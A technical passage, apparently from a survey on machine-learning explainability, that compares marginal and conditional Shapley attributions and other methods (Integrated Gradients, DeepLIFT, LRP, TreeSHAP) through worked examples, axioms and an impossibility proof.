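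However, the "true" attributions in these tests were conditional by definition, so the marginal method was bound to score worse whenever the two rules differed. The linear models show this most clearly. A linear model follows the same straight line far from the data as near them, so strange outputs on impossible inputs cannot explain the marginal method's error. Janzing and colleagues' simulations had the opposite bias.

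In the ten-feature tests with normally distributed data, the tenth feature had no direct influence on the outcome. When the features were correlated, it still received credit under the conditional standard, so a method that gave it almost none was counted as wrong. Yet Aas and colleagues say in an appendix that it would be "very odd" to give credit to a feature that has no influence on the prediction.

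They also tried their best method on real bank data, with 28 features summarizing a year of customers' balances and transactions. The two rules gave quite different attributions to the minimum, mean and maximum balances, which are strongly correlated. For one customer, the two rules gave attributions with opposite signs to a measure of how much the credit account varied.

Since nobody knows the true attributions for real data, Aas and colleagues checked how realistic the filled-in records were by measuring the distance from each one to its ten nearest neighbours in the training data. The conditional records were closer to real customers than the marginal ones when the missing features were strongly correlated with the known ones, and about equally close when the features were nearly uncorrelated. This confirms that the marginal rule runs the model on unrealistic records, but it doesn't show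 that the model's outputs for those records were strange.

An earlier version of the paper by Aas and colleagues also proposed combining the attributions of dependent features into one number for each group. In a linear model, this removes the disagreement between the two rules if the features in the group are correlated only with one another, because the rules then differ only in how they divide credit within the group.

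### Explaining an outlier detector

Frye and colleagues' outlier experiment is stronger evidence, because its standard of correctness does not come from either rule. They generated 10,000 records with 20 features each. In a normal record, all 20 features were noisy readings of the same hidden number, either 0 or 1. In an outlier, the first five were readings of the opposite number. One record in a hundred was an outlier, and an isolation forest, a standard outlier detector made of random trees, identified every outlier.

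These records are outliers because their first five features disagree with the rest. Frye and colleagues therefore counted an explanation as wrong unless it gave those five features the five largest attributions. Marginal explanations were wrong for a quarter of the outliers when there was little noise, and for two-thirds at the highest noise level. Conditional explanations were wrong far less often.

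An idealized detector helps explain why. It outputs 1 if any readings disagree and 0 if they all agree. Suppose an outlier's first five readings are 1, its other fifteen are 0, and x₇, which is 0, is revealed first.

Under the conditional rule, nearly all the matching records are normal ones with 0 everywhere, so the expected output stays close to 0. The marginal rule inserts x₇ = 0 into records of both kinds. Half of them have 1 everywhere else, so the detector flags them as outliers and the expected output rises to ½. Whichever feature comes first gets this half point, although a single reading can't be inconsistent on its own. The other half goes to the first feature whose value is inconsistent with an earlier one, which would get almost the whole point under the conditional rule.

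Averaging over all orders gives approximately:

| | Each of the first five features | Each of the other fifteen |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Conditional | 0.15 | 0.02 |

Both rules still rank the first five features highest, but those features lead by about 9 to 1 under the conditional rule and only 3 to 1 under the marginal rule. A real isolation forest does not treat all spliced records alike, which is probably enough to overturn the smaller lead in many cases. In one example from the experiment, x₇ got more marginal credit than three of the five features that made the record an outlier.

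Frye and colleagues also compared the forest's outputs on filled-in records with its outputs on real ones. When none of the first five features was known, the forest gave the conditional records much the same outputs as normal data. It gave the marginal records very different outputs and classified many of them as outliers.

The task favours the conditional rule, because these outliers are defined as points that break the correlations in the data. But the task is realistic, and someone investigating a flagged transaction would want to know which entries were unusual.

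### Negative importance

The attributions so far explain single predictions. Frye and colleagues also average them over a dataset to see how much each feature contributes to a classifier's accuracy, which they define as the average probability the model gives to the correct answer. For each case, they divide the probability given to the correct answer among the features. The averaged attributions add up to the model's accuracy minus a baseline.

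A marginal average can be negative even for a useful feature. Frye and colleagues show this with two features that one can think of as the severity of a disease and the intensity of its treatment. Here is a made-up version, for a model that outputs exactly the true risk of death:

| Severity | Treatment | Patients in every ten | Risk of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | Light | 4 | 20% |
| Mild | Intensive | 1 | 10% |
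| Severe | Light | 1 | 90% |
| Severe | Intensive | 4 | 80% |

Intensive treatment lowers the risk by 10 points at either level of severity. But patients who get it die more often, because most of them are severely ill.

Suppose we know only that a patient had intensive treatment. The conditional rule predicts a 66% risk of death, which is the actual death rate among such patients. The marginal rule ignores the link between treatment and severity and predicts 45%. This is below the overall average of 50%, so the prediction moves the wrong way, and accuracy falls from 50% to 48.4%.

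If severity is already known, adding treatment under the marginal rule lowers accuracy again, from 72.4% to 70.8%. With only severity known, the rule ignores the link between severity and treatment, and gives mild cases a risk of 15% and severe ones 85%. Predictions close to 0 or 1 score higher on this measure of accuracy, and these are slightly closer than the true risks for most patients.

Treatment therefore gets a marginal value of −1.6 percentage points and a conditional value of +2.7. Someone who read the marginal value as a contribution to accuracy might drop a feature that helps the model.

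Here, though, every combination in the table occurs and the model is right about all of them, so the negative value does not come from running the model on impossible inputs. The marginal rule gives too much weight to combinations that are rare in the data, as Frye and colleagues note of their own example. The marginal calculation is also correct about the model's formula, since the model does lower its output for intensive treatment, but it is a mistake to read the average it produces as a share of accuracy.

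The same thing happened with real data on abalone, a kind of shellfish. Frye and colleagues trained a neural network to predict from eight features whether an abalone was older than the median age. The features included four weights and three lengths, all closely correlated. One feature got a large negative marginal value, while the conditional values stayed positive. Here, strange outputs on impossible shellfish may also have contributed, since a neural network's predictions need not be sensible for an animal that is very long and weighs almost nothing.

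### Two income models with nearly the same predictions

Frye and colleagues also studied census records of 49,000 Americans, using neural networks to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. They compared two networks that were equally accurate and made the same prediction for 98.5% of the data. Sex had a marginal value of zero in the second network but not in the first. The conditional values were similar for both.

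An auditor who looked only at marginal attributions might clear the second network, even though it treats almost everyone the same way the first does. Frye and colleagues conclude that marginal attributions can hide a model's dependence on a sensitive feature.

The conditional attributions reflect the pattern of predictions better here, but they cannot show that anyone hid anything. Sex would get the same conditional attribution in any model with the same outputs on the data, including one whose developers never had a column for sex.

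### When the model is as good as possible

Frye and colleagues show that if the model is perfect, its conditional attributions depend only on the data. Let f_y(x) be the probability that a classifier gives to outcome y. A perfect classifier outputs the true probability, p(y | x), and the conditional rule then gives

v(S) = ∫ p(x_rest | x_S) p(y | x_S, x_rest) dx_rest

The product inside the integral is the joint probability of y and x_rest, given x_S. Integrating over every possible x_rest leaves

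v(S) = p(y | x_S)

This is the true probability of the outcome given the known features, and f no longer appears in it. In the hospital example, the conditional value for intensive treatment was 66% because 66% of such patients die. The marginal value of 45% is not the death rate of any group of patients in the table.

Frye and colleagues checked the result on real data from a survey of drug use. They trained a random forest on ten yes-or-no answers about other drugs, such as ecstasy and mushrooms, to predict whether people had taken LSD. Because there were so few possible combinations of answers, they could compute conditional averages by finding people who matched on the known features.

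They then trained a separate forest for each of the 1,024 subsets of the ten answers and calculated Shapley values from the accuracy of these forests. These values agreed with the conditional values for the original forest. Tree SHAP, a fast method for models made of decision trees, gave values closer to the marginal ones.

So conditional values can show which features are useful for prediction without the need to train a thousand models. But the check also shows why they may describe a particular model poorly. They agreed with the behaviour of 1,024 separately trained forests because all the forests had learned from the same data. If a model has learned something false, its conditional attributions mix its errors with the correlations in the data, and the limit result no longer applies.

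The same ambiguity affects Frye and colleagues' pictures of how a neural network recognizes handwritten digits. Splicing two digits produces a jumble of pen strokes, and the network can make sensible predictions from the result only when nearly all the pixels come from the image being explained. Most of the marginal credit therefore comes from the last steps of the calculation, and the resulting pictures are faint and diffuse. The conditional pictures show the strokes clearly and are easier to interpret, but they are not necessarily more accurate about the network, since they may partly show which pixels are typical of each digit.

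### Conditional attributions have trouble with rare inputs too

Conditional attributions avoid impossible records only if the estimate of the conditional distribution is good. Frye and colleagues offer two ways to estimate it. One trains a generative model to fill in the missing features, and the other trains a second neural network, called a surrogate, to predict the original model's output from any subset of the features. The surrogate was more accurate in all their tests and needed about a tenth as many runs.

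*Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* criticizes both approaches. In its experiments, a generative model of the first kind, trained on small photographs, changed parts of the picture that were supposed to stay fixed, such as the colour of a truck. The paper also proves that the surrogate with the lowest possible training error gives the same answers as exact matching, including the equal split of credit when every value is unique. Frye and colleagues chose their surrogates by error on separate data, which should limit this kind of memorization but may not eliminate it.

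In the paper's example of this error, the model is f = 10x₁ − 10x₂, and a third feature, x₃, is independent of the other two, so its correct conditional attribution is zero. But for the input (3, −3, 10), the value x₃ = 10 is so unusual that the only similar record is the input itself. Even with 100,000 records, a surrogate based on nearby records gave x₃ more credit than it gave x₁ and x₂ on average.

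Even an exact conditional calculation can depend on the model's outputs in regions with little data. If an applicant has an extremely rare income, every record that matches on income is also rare. The conditional rule gives those records full weight, even though the model may have had almost no training on them. Frye and colleagues are right that two models with identical outputs throughout the data distribution get identical conditional attributions, but models that agree only where data are plentiful can get very different ones. This matters because people often want explanations for unusual cases.

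### Are outputs on odd inputs part of the model?

Defenders of marginal attributions can reply that a model's behaviour on odd inputs is part of the model. Someone may mistype an income, a fraudster may invent a combination of answers that no honest applicant would give, or the population may change. An auditor might want to know in advance how the model would respond. If a spliced record gets an absurd score, the fault is in the model, and an explanation that omits this fault makes the model look better than it is.

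This is a good reason to test odd inputs, but a marginal attribution is a poor way to do so. It averages the outputs for ordinary and impossible records into one number, so the auditor cannot tell whether a large attribution comes from the model's normal behaviour or from a few extreme outputs. The odd inputs produced by splicing also may not include typing errors or likely frauds. An auditor would learn more by running the model on chosen odd inputs and reporting those results separately.

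The other common reply is that the conditional rule has its own problem, because it credits features that the model doesn't use. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* describes both objections and mostly uses the conditional rule. The paper explains software agents that learn by trial and error, and it fills in unknown features from the situations the agent encounters, so the agent's behaviour helps determine the data distribution. If an agent learned to take another route through a city, the same decision at the same junction could get a different explanation.

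### Weighting outputs by how common the input is

*Threading the Needle* proposes a compromise called Joint Baseline Shapley. It starts from a single reference record x′ and multiplies each output by the probability density p of the record that produced it:

v(S) = f(x_S, x′_rest) × p(x_S, x′_rest)

An impossible record has a density p of zero, so the model's output on it cannot affect the result. In practice, p comes from a classifier trained to distinguish real records from artificial ones.

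For the lender's ten files, p is simply the share of files with each combination. Take the applicant with high income and high spending, and use low income and low spending as the reference:

| Known features | Income and spending in the record | Score | Share of files | v(S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Low, low | 20 | 0.4 | 8 |
| Income | High, low | 80 | 0.1 | 8 |
| Spending | Low, high | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
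| Both | High, high | 60 | 0.4 | 24 |

The Shapley formula gives +12 to income and +4 to spending, compared with +60 and −20 without the weights. Spending now gets positive credit because high earners who spend a lot are more common than high earners who don't.

The paper proves that this is the only value function that satisfies a list of axioms about the model and the density together. These axioms restate the usual ones for the product of f and p. For example, the attributions add up to f(x)p(x) − f(x′)p(x′), which is 16 here, rather than to the 40-point difference in scores. The list also includes a robustness axiom, which requires that changes to the model's outputs have little effect on v(S) if those changes are small when multiplied by the density.

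But the method no longer explains the score. For example, suppose an applicant with high income and low spending differs from the reference only in income. The applicant scores 80 and the reference scores 20, but their weighted values are both 8 (80 × 0.1 and 20 × 0.4). Income therefore gets zero attribution, which violates sensitivity(a).

*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* gives a more extreme example, with two independent standard normal features and the model f = exp(x₁²/2). The density is proportional to exp(−x₁²/2 − x₂²/2), so multiplying it by f cancels the x₁ term and leaves a function of x₂ alone. All the credit therefore goes to x₂, even though the model uses only x₁. Even the conditional rule would get this right, because the features are independent.

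A test on photographs in *Threading the Needle* illustrates that the two methods explain different quantities. The experimenters removed the pixels that each method ranked highest and measured how quickly the classifier's output fell. Ordinary single-baseline Shapley values, which divide up that output, did best on this measure. When the experimenters instead measured the output multiplied by the density, the best method was Joint Baseline Shapley, which divides up that product.

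### Discarding unrealistic records

The other compromise, manifold-restricted Shapley values, keeps the model's output as the thing to explain. The calculation has four steps:

1. Choose a region Z of realistic inputs, such as all inputs whose density exceeds some threshold.
2. Create spliced records as the marginal rule does.
3. Discard those that fall outside Z.
4. Average the model's outputs over the rest.

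As a formula, this is

v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest) × 1_Z] / P(the spliced record is in Z)

where 1_Z is 1 if the spliced record is in Z and 0 otherwise. Dividing by the probability makes the result an average over the records that remain. The method can also start from the causal version of the rule, if someone supplies a causal graph.

Outputs outside Z have no effect on v(S), so if two models differ by at most δ inside Z, their values of v(S) also differ by at most δ. The paper proves that no other averaging rule with this kind of protection has weights closer to those of the original marginal or causal rule.

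To test the method, the experimenters used two features with a correlation of 0.85 and the model f = x₁. They then changed the model's outputs only outside a region estimated to contain 99.9% of the data, so that the unused x₂ mattered there. Of 500 inputs, the share for which x₂ got more credit than x₁ was:

| | Original model | Changed model |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0% | More than 50% |
| Manifold-restricted | 4% | About 10% |

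For the original model, the conditional rule ranked x₂ first for more than 30% of inputs. Calling this an error assumes that unused features should get no credit, so the result doesn't strengthen the case against conditional attributions. The marginal column is more informative because the marginal rule fails by its own standard, which is to describe how the model behaves on real data.

The method also did well on two real crime datasets, with deliberately biased classifiers that used only race on realistic records. It gave race the most credit in most cases and never ranked an irrelevant column first. The marginal and conditional rules both ranked an irrelevant column first more often than race.

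The 4% in the table shows the drawback of discarding records. Even for the original model, averaging over only the realistic records can give credit to a feature that the model does not use. When features are correlated, knowing the value of one affects which spliced records are realistic, and so which values of the others remain in the average.

This problem is much larger in the lender's files. Suppose Z contains only combinations that make up at least 20% of the files, which leaves "high, high" and "low, low". Records with low spending are then discarded when income is high, and records with low income are discarded when spending is high, so v({income}) and v({spending}) are both 60. With a baseline of 40, each feature gets +10. The marginal attribution to spending was −10 and the conditional one was +2, so this compromise lies outside the range of the two rules it was meant to reconcile.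 If Z contains all four combinations, the result is the same as the marginal attribution.

The two methods treat the axioms as follows:

| | Joint Baseline | Manifold-restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Holds for output times density, not for the output | Holds, with the average output inside Z as the baseline |
| Linearity | Holds | Holds |
| Symmetry | Holds if the model and the density treat two features alike | Holds if the model, the density and Z treat two features alike |
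| Sensitivity(b) | Guaranteed only if the density does not depend on the unused feature either | Guaranteed, under the marginal rule, only if Z allows every value of the unused feature regardless of the others |

No method can satisfy completeness, sensitivity(b) and invariance on the data all at once. With manifold-restricted values, the analyst sets the trade-off among these properties by choosing the region Z. Shrinking Z excludes more of the doubtful outputs, but it moves the attributions further from the marginal ones and gives more credit to correlated features that the model may not use.

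## Implementation invariance, and models that agree only on the data

Invariance on the data is a stronger form of implementation invariance, an older requirement that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed alongside sensitivity(a). Two networks are functionally equivalent if their outputs are equal for every input, including inputs that never occur in practice. A method satisfies implementation invariance if it gives such networks identical attributions, however differently they calculate their outputs.

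The rationale for implementation invariance is that an attribution divides the credit for an output among the inputs, so the steps in between should not affect it. Sundararajan and colleagues add that a network often has more parameters than its function needs, so training could end at different parameters that compute the same function. Separate training runs probably seldom produce exactly the same function. Exact equivalence is more common when an engineer rewrites a finished network, for example by merging two layers to make it faster. If the network screens applications, a rejected applicant would not expect such a rewrite to change the reasons for the rejection.

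### Two networks for one function

Sundararajan and colleagues compare f, the network on which guided backpropagation failed, with a rearranged version, g:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU( ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂) )

g(x₁, x₂) = ReLU( ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂) )

The networks f and g compute the same function. If x₁ is at least 1, then ReLU(x₁) − 1 and ReLU(x₁ − 1) both equal x₁ − 1, so the outer ReLU receives the same number in both networks. If x₁ is below 1, the outer ReLU receives a negative number in f and a negative number or zero in g, so both output 0.

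Between the baseline (0, 0) and the input (3, 1), the output rises from 0 to 1. On the straight line between them, both networks output ReLU(2α − 1), so the slopes with respect to x₁ and x₂ are both 0 on the first half of the line, then 1 and −1 on the second half. Integrated Gradients therefore attributes 3 × ½ = 1.5 to x₁ and 1 × (−½) = −0.5 to x₂ for both networks. The single-baseline Shapley values are also 1.5 and −0.5 for both.

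DeepLIFT, an older method, gives different answers for the two networks. Like an ordinary gradient calculation, it works backwards through the network and multiplies one number per unit. But it replaces the unit's slope at the input with the change in the unit's output between baseline and input, divided by the change in the unit's own input. This gets around saturation because the ratio can be nonzero even when the slope at the input is zero.

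| Unit | Change in what it receives | Change in what it outputs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| f: ReLU(x₁) | 0 to 3 | 0 to 3 | 1 |
| f: ReLU(x₂) | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 1 |
| f: outer ReLU | −1 to 1 | 0 to 1 | ½ |
| g: ReLU(x₁ − 1) | −1 to 2 | 0 to 2 | ⅔ |
| g: ReLU(x₂) | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 1 |
| g: outer ReLU | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 1 |

For f, x₁ gets 3 × 1 × ½ = 1.5 and x₂ gets −1 × 1 × ½ = −0.5. For g, x₁ gets 3 × ⅔ × 1 = 2 and x₂ gets −1.

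The difference comes from where each network subtracts the threshold of 1. Without the threshold, the features' contributions of 3 and −1 would raise the output by 2, but with it the output rises by only 1. Network f subtracts the threshold after combining the features, so DeepLIFT halves both contributions. Network g subtracts it from x₁ alone, so only x₁'s contribution shrinks, from 3 to 2.

Gradients avoid this because the slope of the output with respect to x₁ is defined without reference to intermediate steps. The chain rule guarantees that multiplying the slopes of any intermediate steps gives this overall slope. Sundararajan and colleagues explain DeepLIFT's failure by the lack of such a rule for finite differences in general. Their explanation is right, but the inequality they print to show it is wrong, because in a simple chain with one quantity at each step, the intermediate changes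 cancel and the ratios multiply correctly. The problem arises when a unit combines several inputs that change together. The ratio of ½ in f describes the joint effect of x₁ and x₂, and applying it to each separately is a choice that depends on the network's layout.

### Products, and attention in transformers

The same thing happens with multiplication. Deep SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee proposed as a fast approximation for neural networks, applies the Shapley value layer by layer instead of to the whole network. Sundararajan and Najmi give the example of x₁x₂x₃, where all three inputs are 1 and the baseline is all zeros. If the network calculates (x₁x₂)x₃, Deep SHAP first splits the output equally between x₃ and the product x₁x₂, then splits the product's half equally between x₁ and x₂, so the attributions are ¼, ¼ and ½. If the network calculates x₁(x₂x₃), they are ½, ¼ and ¼. The Shapley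 value of the whole function gives each input ⅓, because the function is symmetric in the three inputs.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) has the same weakness. It calls the output score relevance and passes it back one layer at a time, with each neuron dividing its share among the neurons that fed it. AttnLRP is a version for transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Where a transformer multiplies two internal quantities, AttnLRP gives half of the relevance to each. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) proves that this rule violates implementation invariance. For example, the product of inputs 2, 3 and 4 is 24 however they are grouped, but the inputs receive relevance of 6, 6 and 12 if the network computes (2 × 3) × 4, and 12, 6 and 6 if it computes 2 × (3 × 4). Integrated Gradients from a baseline of zeros gives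 8 to each input in both cases.

You et al. also tested the rule on attention, the operation through which a transformer combines information from different parts of its input. Attention multiplies three matrices, Q, K and V. Some variants leave out the softmax function that normally comes between the two multiplications, and then (QKᵀ)V and Q(KᵀV) are equal. They built two small networks with the same weights that differed only in this grouping, and trained them to recognize handwritten digits. The correlation between the two networks' attributions was 1.0 for Integrated Gradients and 0.79 for AttnLRP.

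This demonstration does not carry over directly to ordinary transformers, because the softmax prevents this regrouping of the matrices. The paper suggests only that standard attention may have a similar problem.

You and colleagues conclude that invariance is necessary for a good explanation but not sufficient. In the same experiment, they compared each feature's attribution with the change in output when they removed that feature. The correlation was −0.37 for Integrated Gradients, and about 0.07 and −0.07 for AttnLRP on the two networks. On short film reviews classified by BERT, a standard transformer, the correlation was −0.05 for Integrated Gradients and 0.22 for AttnLRP. An older LRP variant, which passes relevance back only through V, had the highest correlation, at 0.52.

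Removing one feature at a time is also an imperfect standard. In the product of 2, 3 and 4, setting any input to zero lowers the output by 24, so the three effects add up to 72. A method that satisfies completeness cannot match those numbers, though it could still rank the features in the same order. The low correlations show that the methods measure different things, but we would need a separate argument to establish which one is wrong.

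### Credit for pixels that cannot matter

Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023) report a larger failure in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*. They arranged four photographs in a grid and gave each its own copy of the final part of VGG19, an image classifier. Nothing in the other three photographs could affect the score for the first. The version of LRP they tested, which passes relevance back only to neurons that contribute positively, assigned nearly all the credit to the correct photograph.

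They then inserted a layer that left the function unchanged. Most of its neurons pass on the original signals. Two extra neurons add up the activity from the three irrelevant photographs, one with a plus sign and the other with a minus sign, so they cancel in the next layer.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a neuron receives 5 from the relevant photograph. If it then also receives 95 and −95 from the irrelevant photographs, the total is still 5. But LRP leaves out the −95 and divides the relevance in the ratio 5 to 95, so the irrelevant photographs get 95% of it. In the real network, almost all the relevance moved to photographs that could not affect the score, which violates sensitivity(b) as well as implementation invariance.

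Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a layer, but someone could add one on purpose to choose which pixels LRP highlights. Every output would stay the same, so an auditor who could only run the network could not detect the change.

The same version of LRP also did best in another of Rao and colleagues' tests, which used grids of photographs from different classes and measured how much of the positive credit fell on the photograph of the class in question. They think it did well because ignoring negative contributions preserves the pattern of credit from the network's last layers. Ignoring them makes the pictures clearer but leaves out part of the calculation, so a convincing picture is weak evidence that a method describes the function correctly.

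### Two trees for one lender

TreeSHAP, the fast method for models made of decision trees, has two versions, and the attributions from the "path-dependent" version can depend on how a tree arranges its splits. To calculate v(S), this version starts at the top of the tree. At a split on a known feature, it follows the applicant's branch. At a split on an unknown feature, it follows both branches and averages the results, weighting each by the share of training cases that took that branch.

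The lender's formula can be written as a tree that asks about income first and then spending, or the other way round. Both trees give every applicant the same score. For the applicant with high income and high spending, the ten files give:

| | v({income}) | v({spending}) | Income | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree that asks about income first | 64 | 30 | +27 | −7 |
| Tree that asks about spending first | 70 | 48 | +21 | −1 |
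| Marginal, either tree | 70 | 30 | +30 | −10 |
| Conditional, either tree | 64 | 48 | +18 | +2 |

In the first tree, when only income is known, the calculation follows the high-income branch, where the weights for spending come only from the five files with high incomes. These weights reflect the correlation, so v({income}) equals the conditional value of 64. When only spending is known, the calculation averages over income, using the shares in all ten files, before it reaches the question about spending. That average does not reflect the correlation, so v({spending}) equals the marginal value of 30. In the second tree, v({income}) equals its marginal value and v({spending}) equals its conditional value.

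The two rows for the trees match the causal Shapley values under two different assumptions, one that income affects spending and the other that spending affects income. The feature a tree splits on first is not evidence about causes, so this match gives a reader no reason to accept either assumption.

*On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* proves that path-dependent TreeSHAP is not implementation invariant, using two trees that compute the same function and separate the training cases almost equally well. The feature with the largest attribution differs between the trees for a non-negligible share of the data. More data would not fix this, because the values generally approach neither the marginal nor the conditional attributions. *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (2024) gives a second proof using another pair of trees, whose partial dependence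 curves are identical.

Sundararajan and Najmi report that Lundberg said in an email that the method implicitly assumes the features follow "the distribution generated by the tree". That assumption cannot fully explain the lender's case. The branch counts of either tree reproduce the ten files exactly, and under that distribution the conditional value for high spending is 48, but the first tree gives 30.

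Path-dependent TreeSHAP can also credit a feature that doesn't affect the score if the tree splits on it. Suppose the score is 60 × income, but the tree splits on spending first. Spending then gets +9 for the same applicant, whereas it gets zero in a tree that splits only on income. Tree-growing programs would seldom make such a split for a model this simple.

The other version, interventional TreeSHAP, estimates marginal Shapley values from a set of reference cases and depends only on the function.

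### Rewriting networks in a standard form

One repair, called canonization, is to rewrite every network in a standard form before explaining it. This works well for batch normalization, a layer that rescales signals inside many image classifiers. After training, the rescaling is fixed, so it can be merged into the neighbouring layer's weights. Rao and colleagues merged these layers before applying LRP, so a network with separate normalization layers and its merged equivalent get the same attributions.

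Merging removes only one source of variation. The two ReLU networks above contain no normalization layers, so merging would not make DeepLIFT agree on them. Transformers generally use a different kind of normalization, whose rescaling depends on each input and so cannot be merged in advance. You et al. suggest treating a whole attention block as one unit, but leave developing a remedy to future work.

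A standard form can make attributions consistent but still arbitrary. If researchers always wrote a triple product as (x₁x₂)x₃, AttnLRP would give 6, 6 and 12 every time, and the third input would get twice the credit of each of the others only because of the convention. Treating the triple product as a single unit and dividing its relevance equally would give all three inputs the same credit, however the product is written.

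### Is the requirement empty, or unwanted?

Many methods satisfy implementation invariance automatically. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) defines the axiom as requiring that attributions depend only on the mathematical mapping from inputs to outputs. Any method defined as a rule that takes a function and returns attributions therefore satisfies it by definition. Sundararajan and colleagues note that the economists who developed these axioms for sharing costs did not need to state this one, because they worked with cost functions directly. Even very bad rules satisfy it, such as giving all the credit to whichever feature comes first in the alphabet.

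The axiom is more useful as a test of algorithms. Marginal and conditional Shapley values depend only on the function and the data, so any exact algorithm for either must give equivalent models equal results. Deep SHAP and path-dependent TreeSHAP do not, so they do not compute either quantity exactly.

The other objection is that someone may want to know how a network computes its output. Two programs can compute the same function in different ways, and an explanation that must be the same for both cannot describe how either one does it. Suppose a lender's program adds points for being male in one step and subtracts them in a later one. Gender has no effect on any score, so every method that satisfies sensitivity(b) gives it zero attribution. A regulator might still want to know about the two steps, for example because a later change to one of them could stop them from cancelling.

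This is a good reason to study the internals, but a poor defence of DeepLIFT or LRP. In the altered VGG19, the signals from the irrelevant photographs are present inside the network, but an accurate description would include both the positive signal and the negative one that cancels it. LRP reports only the positive signal and presents the result as credit for the output.

Researchers who look for circuits in language models assign scores to internal components, which an equivalent network may not have. Implementation invariance still applies when they treat the activity at some layer as the input to the rest of the network. The scores for that activity should then not depend on how the rest of the network computes its output.

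Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that their work does not address the logic a network uses. But an invariant method can help find a fault in the implementation if the fault affects the function. When they applied Integrated Gradients to a network that predicts the activity of molecules, several atoms in the same molecule got identical attributions despite having bonds to different atoms. This happened because a flaw in the architecture made atoms contribute identically if they had the same type and the same number of bonds of each kind.

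### Models that agree on everything that can occur

Implementation invariance applies only to models that agree on all inputs. Invariance on the data extends this to models that agree on all inputs that can occur, even if they differ elsewhere. Invariance on the data is therefore the stronger requirement, and DeepLIFT, LRP and path-dependent TreeSHAP all fail it because they fail implementation invariance.

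Frye and colleagues point out that when features constrain one another, the same behaviour on the data has many possible formulas. In the earlier copying example, x₁ and x₂ are always equal and are 0 or 1 equally often, so x₂ − x₁ is zero for every real case, and adding any multiple of it to a model changes nothing that anyone could observe:

f_c = x₁ + c(x₂ − x₁)

For the input (1, 1), the attributions to x₁ and x₂ are:

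| c | Formula | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | x₁ | ½ and 0 | ¼ and ¼ |
| ½ | (x₁ + x₂)/2 | ¼ and ¼ | ¼ and ¼ |
| 1 | x₂ | 0 and ½ | ¼ and ¼ |
| 10 | 10x₂ − 9x₁ | −4.5 and 5 | ¼ and ¼ |

A developer can choose c to produce any pair of marginal attributions that add up to ½. The conditional attributions are the same for every c, because the conditional rule runs the model only on inputs that can occur.

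The same substitution can remove a sensitive feature. If the other features determine an applicant's gender, a developer can replace gender in the formula with the expression that predicts it. The marginal attribution to gender falls to zero, but every real applicant gets the same score as before. Frye and colleagues came close to this in practice with their two income models.

*Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* tests how well this protection holds when models agree only where data are plentiful. The experiment used a neural network trained on census data to predict income, with a deliberate bias based on sex. The experimenters retrained it to reverse the effect of sex on unrealistic inputs while keeping its predictions the same for more than 99% of test cases. The marginal importance of sex fell sharply, and its conditional importance fell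 by more than half.

That second result probably overstates the weakness of the conditional rule. In one of the two conditional tests, the experimenters altered the surrogate network that estimates the conditional values, which is part of the explanation rather than the model. In the other, they estimated each conditional value from 100 samples and an approximate density, so unrealistic inputs may have had more influence than in an exact calculation.

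### Why no method can have all three

The models f = x₁ and g = x₂ are enough to prove that sensitivity(b), completeness and invariance on the data conflict. As before, the two features are always equal. Both models output 1 at the input (1, 1), and both have an average output of ½.

1. f does not depend on x₂, so by sensitivity(b) x₂ gets zero. By completeness the attributions add up to ½, so x₁ gets ½.
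2. g does not depend on x₁, so by the same reasoning x₁ gets zero and x₂ gets ½.
3. f and g have equal outputs on every input that can occur, so by invariance on the data their attributions must be equal. But x₁ gets ½ for f and zero for g.

The proof uses only the definitions and does not rely on Shapley values, linearity or symmetry, so replacing the Shapley value with another way of sharing credit cannot remove the conflict. Frye and colleagues come close to stating this conflict when they rewrite a model without gender, but they use the example to argue against marginal attributions.

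*The Attribution Impossibility* proves a different result with a similar name: no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete. In that paper, a complete ranking orders every pair of features, and a stable ranking is the same for every model in a set of comparable models. Those models may give different outputs for real cases, whereas f and g never do.

The conflict is exact only if some combinations of values are impossible. All four combinations occur in the lender's files, so any model that agrees with the lender's model on every possible applicant is the same function. Marginal attributions therefore satisfy all three requirements. But strong correlation causes nearly the same problem. Suppose x₁ and x₂ differ in 1% of cases, with each still equally likely to be 0 or 1. Then f and g disagree on only 1% of cases, yet steps 1 and 2 still give them completely different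 attributions. The conditional attributions at (1, 1) are 0.255 and 0.245 for f, and the reverse for g.

Every method has to give up at least one of the three. With the two features always equal again, the attributions to x₁ and x₂ are:

| Method | For f = x₁ | For g = x₂ | Gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal Shapley | ½ and 0 | 0 and ½ | Invariance on the data |
| Single-baseline Shapley or Integrated Gradients, from (0, 0) | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 | Invariance on the data |
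| Conditional Shapley | ¼ and ¼ | ¼ and ¼ | Sensitivity(b) |
| Manifold-restricted Shapley, keeping only possible inputs | ¼ and ¼ | ¼ and ¼ | Sensitivity(b) |
| Joint Baseline Shapley, from (0, 0) | ¼ and ¼ | ¼ and ¼ | Sensitivity(b), and completeness for the output |
| Removing one feature at a time, conditional on the rest | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | Completeness |

Integrated Gradients can also give f and g different attributions, even though they agree at every point on its straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), where x₁ = x₂. The method uses the slope with respect to x₁, which depends on how the output changes when x₁ changes alone, and changing x₁ alone moves the point off the line.

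The last method in the table subtracts from f(x) the expected output given every feature except i. An unused feature gets zero, since the model's output does not depend on it. The method is also invariant on the data, because it never uses an impossible input. But either feature can be recovered from the other, so removing just one does not change the expected output. Both features therefore get zero, and none of the ½ is explained.

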